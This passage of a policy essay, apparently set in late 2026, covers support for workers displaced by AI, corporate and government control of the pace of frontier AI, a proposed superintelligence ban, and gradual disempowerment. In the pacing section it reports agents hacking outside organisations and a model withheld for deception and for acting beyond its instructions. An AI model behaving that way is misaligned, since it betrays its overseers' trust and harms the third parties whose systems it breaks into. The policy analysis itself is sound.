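Public institutions probably can't keep up, because three things that made the 2020 response possible would be missing. The first is a clear start. In 2020, governments closed businesses themselves, on known dates, and new unemployment claims rose thirtyfold. Nothing similar has happened with AI, and Evermore puts new claims in 2026 at about the same level as just before the pandemic.

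The second is a visible rise in unemployment. One of the main bills in Congress would extend benefits to 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. With a labour force of about 170 million, reaching that rate would take 7.7 million more unemployed people than there were in November. Young people who stay in education or stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the decline in entry-level jobs since 2022 could continue for years without unemployment reaching this threshold.

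The third is the expectation that the jobs would return. Furlough still supported 1.14 million jobs when it ended in September 2021, yet unemployment hardly rose because employers needed their staff again. If AI had taken over the work, furlough would only have postponed the dismissals and done nothing for people not yet hired.

When American workers gradually lost jobs to Chinese competition, the federal Trade Adjustment Assistance programme replaced little of their lost income. Workers had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade, and in 2022 the programme stopped accepting new groups of workers. Equitable Growth (2026) cites research suggesting that the failure to help people through such disruption fuelled right-wing populism.

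A slow loss at least gives lawmakers more time. In an October 2026 poll, nearly 80% of Americans said protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important. But Congress has had 46 years to act on the commission's 1980 report, so more time may not be enough.

### What politicians and companies have proposed

Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the broadest of the recent bills in October. Blake (2026) reports in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that the bill would create the 52-week extension and pay displaced workers for up to 26 additional weeks while they retrain. It would also set up a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the normal system. Democrats lacked a Senate majority at the time, so the bill had little chance of passing without Republican support.

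Wyden's allowance resembles one in an earlier bill, summarised by Senator Michael Bennet (2025), that explicitly includes new entrants to the labour force. NELP's *Why Today’s Graduates Need a Jobseekers’ Allowance* describes the earlier allowance as up to $250 a week for at most six months, or at most $6,500 in total. That would help with rent during a job search but is far below a graduate's salary.

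Other bills rely more on training:

- Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax large technology companies to pay for training, a stronger safety net and paid work that leads to a credential.
- Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would create a temporary fund and pay for it through AI infrastructure, without directly taxing the use of AI.
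- A bill from Representative Sam Liccardo would give companies tax credits for training and hiring and encourage partnerships with colleges, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New bill would reward companies for training and hiring the human workforce* (2026).

The measures Congress has adopted do little for today's graduates. Congress created investment accounts for newborns, but its 2025 budget law also made deep cuts to food aid and Medicaid, which some people without unemployment benefits rely on.

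Anthropic proposes monthly payments for beginners who can't find work after a documented search, but only once unemployment is around 10%. At lower unemployment, it would give young adults investment accounts, which it admits would not cushion losses in the near term. Platformer's *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI* describes a plan from Molly Kinder, a researcher on work and AI, under which companies that cut young workers would have to pay for white-collar apprenticeships. This addresses firms' weak incentive to train, though someone would have to decide how many beginners each firm should have hired.

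Some critics think it is a mistake to design aid specifically for workers harmed by AI. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* warns that lawmakers could spend money on early-career workers and then discover that mid-career workers needed it more, and recommends strengthening general unemployment insurance instead. Beginners have a particular reason to prefer general support. Someone who has never been hired can't prove that AI is the reason, so a benefit that required such proof would exclude them.

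Private money is available sooner, but there isn't much of it. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that RAISE US, the nonprofit Gina Raimondo co-founded, started with more than $500 million for education and training. It is beginning in four states. Anthropic has pledged $350 million, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Has a Concept of a Plan*. The table compares these sums with pandemic benefits and with the cost of a jobseeker's allowance if unemployment reached 10%. That rate is the lower end of Amodei's 2025 forecast and would mean about 10 million more people out of work.

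| Support | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| US pandemic unemployment benefits, for 53 million people | $850 billion | $16,000 |
| $250 a week for six months, for 10 million people | $65 billion | $6,500 |
| RAISE US and Anthropic's pledge, shared among 10 million people | $850 million | $85 |

Economists' forecasts imply a lower cost. Their median forecast for 2030, even with rapid AI progress, was 6% unemployment, or about 3.4 million more unemployed people than now. Paying all 3.4 million the allowance for six months would cost $22 billion.

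Supporting only beginners would cost even less. If a tenth of the roughly 2.75 million people who left high school for work or finished a degree in 2024 had claimed the full allowance, the total would have been about $1.8 billion.

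## Who decides how fast AI is developed?

In late 2026, a few companies controlled how fast frontier AI was developed in the United States, and they could train and release models without approval from any public body. Three states had passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety plans, but the federal government relied on voluntary promises. Campaigners had asked Congress and the courts to slow the companies down, but neither had yet done so.

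AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when companies develop AI above a certain level of capability, in one country or worldwide. Delaying a model's release doesn't necessarily control development, because the developer may still use the unreleased model to help build the next one.

### What companies have decided on their own

OpenAI announced in August that it was slowing development, after its agents hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also held back its new model, Astra, because of what it called "critical" cybersecurity capabilities. TechSpot noted that the announcement came just over a week after Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. Political pressure may have contributed to the decision, although OpenAI cited safety reasons.

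OpenAI also stopped its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It had not said when the run would resume, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. But OpenAI released Astra after a short wait, on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

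At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it did so because the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

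Anthropic went further and delayed the training of its next model. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, would start in January instead of November. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no incident prompted the decision, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

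Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). This wait at least addresses the use of unreleased models inside the company. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only days.

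Outsiders can't easily tell how much a company has given up by pausing. When StanislavKrym (2026) shared Anthropic's announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company might have finished pretraining some models and be about to use its computers for later stages of training. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause because Amodei had spoken so publicly.

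Independent evaluators could provide a better check. Since October, six people from METR have had access at Anthropic similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had a year earlier, and thought much of the acceleration came from AI itself. OpenAI has agreements with four outside assessors, but it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These evaluators can publish their findings but have no power to stop a project.

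The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its technology advanced faster than its safeguards, and that Meta and OpenAI made similar promises in 2025. It complains that none of them took meaningful steps to keep these promises. The delays that followed weaken this complaint, but each company still judges for itself whether the conditions for a pause have been met, and it can change those conditions. OpenAI now considers its original safety framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. It may well be right, but nobody outside the company had to approve the new rules.

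Competition also limits how much a company will slow down alone. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day it announced the six-week delay, less than two weeks after it had raised $81 billion on the stock market. Investors don't seem to have regarded the delay as a serious loss, but they might react differently to a delay of six months.

Both companies say they want public authorities to be involved. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for AI laboratories to act together and for governments to change the laboratories' incentives and help monitor them. On 30 November, Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei wants a law blocking companies from training or deploying models above certain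 capability levels unless safety has also improved. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

Companies' public proposals may differ from what they ask lawmakers for. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and would be rewritten. Evaluators would not have needed a licence. Six weeks later, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations they license.

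### What governments require

The three state laws mainly require companies to disclose information. The table draws on *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
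| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws leave the most important choices to the developer. Each company writes its own framework, decides how much risk to accept and chooses when to train its next model. OpenAI (2026), for example, published a framework in May that applies parts of its existing safety rules to the requirements of California and the European Union. Citizens and regulators can see what a company has promised and complain if it breaks those promises, but they can't use these laws to make it slow down.

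The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the largest first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Companies may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

The federal government has asked for even less. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it recommends for frontier models:

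1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An external auditor or evaluator tests the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duties and gives no official the power to halt a project. Trump called it "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. The accord mentions possible later laws, and Amodei described it as only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

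Self-policing works only if executives act on warnings from their staff. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have listened to those warnings, but its members would still answer to the company's owners.

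Trump's choice to regulate AI lightly is also a policy on how fast it is developed. He describes AI as a race with China and told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" it. In June, before the accord, Amodei said that Trump's earlier executive order on AI should go further and require tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports.

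On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to propose a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

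The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither government has agreed to limit development. The AI Futures Project would like an international effort to control the pace, but suggests that starting with domestic rules may be best because they don't have to wait for a treaty.

### Sued for slowing down and for not slowing down

Two lawsuits filed in autumn 2026 make nearly opposite complaints. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported.

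Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to sell less or improve their products more slowly, which would hurt customers. A company may normally slow down on its own, but agreeing with rivals to slow down is legally risky, even for the sake of safety. This is awkward because companies are more willing to slow down if their rivals do too.

Some public bodies have encouraged frontier laboratories to coordinate. Two weeks before the suit, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all of them to negotiate a shared framework for pacing AI development that third parties could verify. The letter presented this as a response to how quickly AI was advancing, not as a substitute for government action.

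Amodei has asked the federal government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies can discuss safety. Altman said safety work doesn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November, most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the same limits for every company would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other.

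On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen filed the second suit, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, in San Francisco. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

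Courts are an uncertain way to control the pace of a technology, because a judge decides whether a company broke an existing law, not how much risk society should accept. But a lawsuit can proceed without a majority in Congress, and it can force companies to hand over internal documents, so even an unsuccessful case could help the public learn what the companies knew.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

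Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September, when it did not yet have a number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It had not become law by early December. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, was a priority for the next Congress.

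In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar summarise the bill's two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

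The first definition is much broader than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, which requires AI to far outperform everyone at nearly everything. A system could meet the first definition by matching people at many tasks, and it isn't clear whether that means average people or experts. Reason magazine argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI, which is at least possible on a literal reading of the summary.

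The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI has built a model that it considered too deceptive to release, so this part of the bill could apply to existing systems.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, while development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get approval before releasing it. The summary gives no end date for the pause, so its length would depend on how quickly the government could set up the department and agree on rules.

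Anyone who tried to evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning the government could dissolve them. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

Under this bill, elected officials would control the pace of AI much more directly than they do now. The president would appoint the department's head, and voters could replace the president. A future president could also use the department to approve almost anything. Casar argues that relying on companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

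Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes one of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". These employees know the technology well, but they are a small group and may not represent their colleagues. Fortune also reports that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

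ITIF (2026), a think tank for technology policy, opposed the bill on the day its sponsors announced it. Its president, Daniel Castro, made three main objections:

- More capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs, and a ban would sacrifice much of this.
- The benefits are already tangible, while many of the gravest risks are speculative. Safety research should therefore continue alongside development.
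- China would not stop, so a ban would give it a strategic advantage without removing the risks.

The objection about benefits applies more to the pause than to the ban. Existing AI tools can still help medical researchers, and Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. But if the pause lasted for years, or if the government read the definition of superintelligence broadly, people could lose useful tools that are not superintelligent.

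ITIF is right that nobody has observed a superintelligence, let alone a catastrophe caused by one. But in 2026, several companies' models broke into outside systems without permission. These incidents show that developers can't always control the models they already have, though they don't prove that extinction is likely.

China is the hardest problem for the bill's supporters. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls, but the American pause would start without waiting for China. Casar acknowledges that some people oppose a domestic pause for this reason. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the bill. He wants a "more measured approach" and has called for an enforceable deal between the United States and China.

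Still, ITIF goes too far in saying that a ban would do nothing to eliminate the risks. American companies have the most advanced models, so stopping them would remove the most immediate source of danger. But Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so how long a ban would help would depend on what China did next.

Other bills would also affect the pace of AI development. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders announced in February and which was introduced in March as S. 4214, would halt new data centres. In June, Sanders proposed a public investment fund, financed by a one-time tax on the shares of the largest AI companies. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a milder bipartisan bill, would have a federal agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely, though Common Dreams notes that these would be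 voluntary.

### What the public says

Most Americans think AI is advancing too fast, but they agree less on what to do about it than campaigners sometimes suggest. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025 and reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

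The 64% combines two groups. People who chose "until proven safe" might welcome superintelligence once scientists were satisfied, while the others want a permanent ban like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill. The question was also about a technology that doesn't exist, and most respondents had probably thought little about how anyone would prove it safe.

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* in October 2026. The finding is more persuasive because AP-NORC doesn't campaign for a ban. It also concerns the speed of AI as people now experience it. But someone who says AI is developing too fast could be worried about jobs, schoolwork or fake videos, and might prefer better rules for how AI is used over limits on building it.

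Votes on data centres, such as the November 2026 ballot measures, are even harder to interpret. A person might vote against a data centre because of noise, water use or electricity bills and still be happy for AI to advance quickly elsewhere.

The industry also spends heavily to influence how voters make these choices. In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others were putting more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a network of political committees that would oppose strict AI regulation in the midterms. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The industry therefore funds both sides, while citizens who disagree with both have no comparable sum to spend.

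### Does building superintelligence require consent?

Critics such as Torres say that building superintelligence without people's consent is tyranny. Their objection is about who has the right to decide, so it applies even if superintelligence would turn out well. If a few executives expose everyone to an enormous and perhaps irreversible change, and nobody affected can refuse it or remove them, they hold the kind of power that democracies normally try to prevent.

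Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors could read the warning and decide not to buy shares, but everyone else would share the risk without being offered a choice.

Requiring every person's consent would let a single objector stop any technology, so in practice people consent to shared risks through governments they can vote out. Defenders of the companies can therefore reply that elected legislatures can act, and that some have. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, and Congress could pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act if enough members wanted to. Americans also elected a president who openly favours fast development. On this view, the current pace is a democratic choice, even if many people dislike it.

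That reply is a strong objection to the word "tyranny", but it doesn't show that the public has agreed to superintelligence. Legislators may fail to act because they are divided, busy or under pressure from donors, rather than because voters approve. The decision also affects people in countries that have no say in American elections. International agreements would give those people some influence through their own governments, but the Manchester Compact is still far from doing so.

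Another reply is that people choose AI every day. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. This is good evidence that people find existing AI useful, and a ban that took it away would override their choices. But someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to companies developing AI that could escape human control. Many people also have to use AI because their school or employer expects it.

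Polls are better evidence that voters want legislators to consider the issue than that they support a particular law. Respondents don't have to weigh a pause against delayed medicines or a Chinese lead in AI, as legislators do, and their opinions may change once they see the drawbacks. Opponents of a ban can fairly say that polls aren't a mandate for one, but by the same reasoning polls can't justify going ahead with development.

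Perhaps the best reason for caution about a ban is that it would require a powerful state. The proposed department would monitor frontier AI at every stage, decide which systems counted as superintelligent and supervise their destruction. The vague definition and prison terms of up to 20 years could let officials threaten companies they disliked or favour others. A government with sole access to the strongest AI would also be dangerous. OpenAI argues that competition between companies helps prevent this concentration of power.

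This is a reason to limit the state's power, but it does not mean that companies should keep theirs. Democracies already let governments approve medicines and inspect nuclear plants. A law on the pace of AI could define the forbidden capabilities more precisely, let companies appeal to a court, and require the department to publish its reasons. It could also expire unless Congress renewed it. These checks would make a ban slower and easier to challenge, but also harder to abuse.

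Critics such as O'Sullivan object to debating superintelligence at all, arguing that it draws attention away from holding companies accountable now. Trump's actions on the day of the accord give this some support. He ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which makes existing products sound more impressive, while the accord imposed no new duties on the companies that make them. If a faulty AI system rejects a worker for a job, that worker needs a right to an explanation and an appeal, whether or not anyone ever builds superintelligence.

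But concern about future catastrophe doesn't always compete with concern about present harms. Fear of catastrophe helped bring about state laws that require companies to report incidents today. Outside evaluators who investigate control over powerful models can also reveal ordinary negligence. O'Sullivan's objection applies best to politicians and executives who discuss distant dangers while resisting rules that would apply now.

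Many of the people who will live longest with the results are too young to vote. An American who had just turned 15 at the November 2026 midterms can't vote in a regular federal election until 2030. If powerful AI arrives as soon as Amodei expects, it will come before that teenager can vote in one.

Children cannot vote, but adults can consider children's interests when they vote. Young people also stand to gain the most from new medicines and other benefits of AI, so they would not necessarily all vote for a slower pace. But if a superintelligence escaped human control, they could not reverse that when they reached voting age, the way they can help repeal most laws their parents' generation passed.

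## Would losing work weaken citizens' hold on government?

If AI took over most paid work, citizens would probably lose some influence over their governments. States listen to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. But people without paid work can still vote, and retired people get a great deal from governments by voting. No state has been able to run without its people's labour, so the evidence comes from partial comparisons. The closest comparison, with oil-rich countries, gives mixed results.

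The full argument also assumes that AI can do nearly all work, which even superintelligence might not bring about.

### From lost jobs to lost influence

A rentier state lives on income such as oil revenue and depends little on taxing its people's work. Many such states govern badly and leave most of their people poor, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could do the same to every country. Their argument has five steps:

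1. Firms replace workers with AI, starting with junior office staff and moving up.
2. Money can then buy almost any result without hiring people, so owning capital matters much more than having skills.
3. Governments get most of their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI, and little from taxes on pay.
4. Schools, infrastructure and fair courts stop bringing in money, because they no longer turn people into better taxpayers.
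5. People with no income and no useful labour have little to bargain with, so they depend on the goodwill of those in power.

Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's education and later collects $400,000 in taxes on that person's pay. The government gains even if no politician cares about children. If AI cuts that pay to a few thousand dollars a year, the government gets almost nothing back. Drago and Laine therefore aren't reassured by the idea that parents will always want human teachers, because a government with no financial reason to educate children may not fund the schools.

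Governments also spend money on things that bring no financial return, such as care for the dying, because voters want them to. Drago and Laine accept that people matter to those in power partly because they can vote or revolt. So they also have to explain why votes would lose their force.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. The paper argues that people keep institutions on their side in two ways: explicitly, through actions such as voting or boycotting a company, and implicitly, because institutions need people's work and cooperation to function. A tax office, for example, needs staff and mostly willing taxpayers, and police officers can refuse an order. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because no state has ever run without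 it.

In the milder scenario, elections continue. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Crime may fall and public services may improve, but citizens find it harder to understand or challenge decisions. Protests also matter less, because the state can predict them and doesn't need the protesters' cooperation. In the extreme scenario, the state comes to treat people as a security risk or a source of delay.

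In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), participants who read that AI handled routine government tasks and brought clear benefits trusted the government somewhat more than those who read about purely human management, but they also felt less in control. Participants only read descriptions, so the experiment can't show whether citizens really lose control when governments use AI.

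### Who would end up in charge

The two works disagree about who would gain the power that citizens lost. Drago and Laine mainly fear that it would go to governments, companies and anyone who owned a lot of capital when AI replaced labour. Kulveit and colleagues think that politicians and executives could lose control too. A minister who insists on understanding every decision will be slower than one who trusts the AI. If countries compete, those that keep people in charge may fall behind.

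They also differ on remedies. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes individuals more productive, and to spread it widely so that people stay economically useful. They also want stronger democratic institutions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, but write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, giving everyone their own AI might not be enough, because each owner would have the same reason to let the AI decide.

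Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also expects very capable AI to end the dependence between elites and workers, but calls the worst outcome a "tail risk", meaning it is unlikely but would be terrible. Carvalho adds that AI companies could punish a country by cutting off its access to AI, much as workers put pressure on an employer by striking. A state that no longer needed its workers would therefore still have to please the companies that supplied its AI and paid much of its tax revenue.

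### What oil-rich countries show

Research on oil gives the comparison some support. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways, including region and history, so oil may not be the cause.

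Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and asked whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil or minerals. They found no such effect in the long run, and some of their results suggested the opposite.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only around the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Many governments then took control of their oil industries and kept the profit themselves.

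If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the profits from AI. These now go mainly to private companies, so a government can't fund itself from them without taxing those companies or taking them over. A government that took over the companies might become more independent of its citizens, but the companies would lose some of their power over the government.

Strong institutions also seem to help. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the best-known case, had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an effective bureaucracy and little corruption, long before it found oil. Its national fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each resident.

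Countries that get similar shares of their revenue from natural resources can turn out very differently. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway is among the richest and most democratic countries in the world. In Congo, nearly three in four people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, according to a World Bank estimate that Drago and Laine quote.

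This is encouraging for existing democracies, but Norway doesn't test the full argument. About 70% of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and it still needs Norwegians to teach, fight and run the oil industry. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil for this reason, and also because AI won't run out. A state that relied on AI for revenue would therefore lack the reason oil states have to develop other industries before their wells run dry.

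Rich democracies are still far from depending on AI for government revenue. Corporate taxes of every kind made up only 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. In the United States, taxes on pay provide most federal revenue. Drago and Laine suggest watching these shares, which would give some warning if governments began to depend less on their people's work.

Oman shows that a government can look after people without answering to them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, and most people stayed very poor.

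Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose research Drago and Laine draw on, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers who fear an uprising spend money on their people, while those who feel safe keep more of it for themselves. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because such a government could spot nearly every threat early and use armed drones against the rest.

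### Revolts, soldiers and the right to vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that fear of revolt led elites in nineteenth-century Europe to give the vote to people who would use it to tax them. In their view, elites needed to make a promise that they couldn't easily break.

Suppose people can revolt in only one year out of ten, and a revolt would be worth $200 a year to each of them after its costs. The elite can afford to pay each person $1,000 not to revolt, but will do so only in years when a revolt is possible. That averages $100 a year, less than the $200 from a revolt, so people revolt anyway. If they get the vote, they can tax the elite every year and gain $300 a year each. The elite prefers this to losing everything in a revolution.

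This theory supports only part of the argument about AI. It relies on people's ability to threaten the elite, which doesn't depend on having a job. Unemployed people may even have more time and reason to revolt. The danger in this theory comes from AI that makes revolt hopeless, which a government could acquire while most people still had work.

Other historians and economists doubt that fear of revolt explains so much. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that many members of the British elite wanted more voters because a larger electorate would give politicians more reason to spend money on things that helped everyone, such as clean water and sewers. When the electorate was small, politicians could win by doing favours for a few people. Women also won the vote in many countries without threatening a revolution.

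Some evidence also supports the threat theory. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that English constituencies close to the rural riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform. Fear of revolt was probably one of several reasons for extending the vote. If so, removing that fear wouldn't necessarily lead elites to take the vote away, especially now that parties, courts and voters would resist.

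Drago and Laine also describe how weapons have affected who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could fight with bronze weapons dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to equip large armies of ordinary people, and power spread more widely. AI could reverse this if a few people could command an army of machines. *How to make the future better* warns that even democracies could become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies.

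However, states that stopped relying on mass armies haven't usually taken away people's rights. The United States ended conscription in 1973 without taking the vote from anyone. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has been a stable democracy for most of the time since. Democracies don't seem to need mass armies to keep the vote.

Soldiers' ability to refuse orders may matter more. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers still met and voted within hours to lift it. The Constitutional Court later credited citizens who resisted and soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. Machines built to obey might have closed the building before the vote. This risk comes from automating the police and army, so a country could reduce it by keeping people in those jobs, even if it automated others.

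### How voters react to automation

Studies of industrial robots show that automation can change how people vote. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. Someone who lost a factory job to a robot might now work in a shop, so they estimated which jobs each person would probably have had before robots spread. They measured each person's exposure to automation by combining this estimate with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. People with greater exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after they accounted for attitudes to immigration, cultural traditionalism and globalisation.

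In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared how American local labour markets voted in the 2016 presidential election. Support for Donald Trump was significantly higher where workers were more exposed to robots, and trade and offshoring did not explain the difference. They estimate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not grown in the years just before the election.

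Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect could have changed the result. So could many other things, and the estimate assumes that the campaigns would have been the same without the robots. The finding about local support is more reliable than the claim about who would have become president.

These studies measure how voters reacted, not whether they lost power. If Frey and colleagues are right, people in places that lost work to robots helped choose a president, which is a great deal of influence, but it doesn't show whether they then got the policies they wanted.

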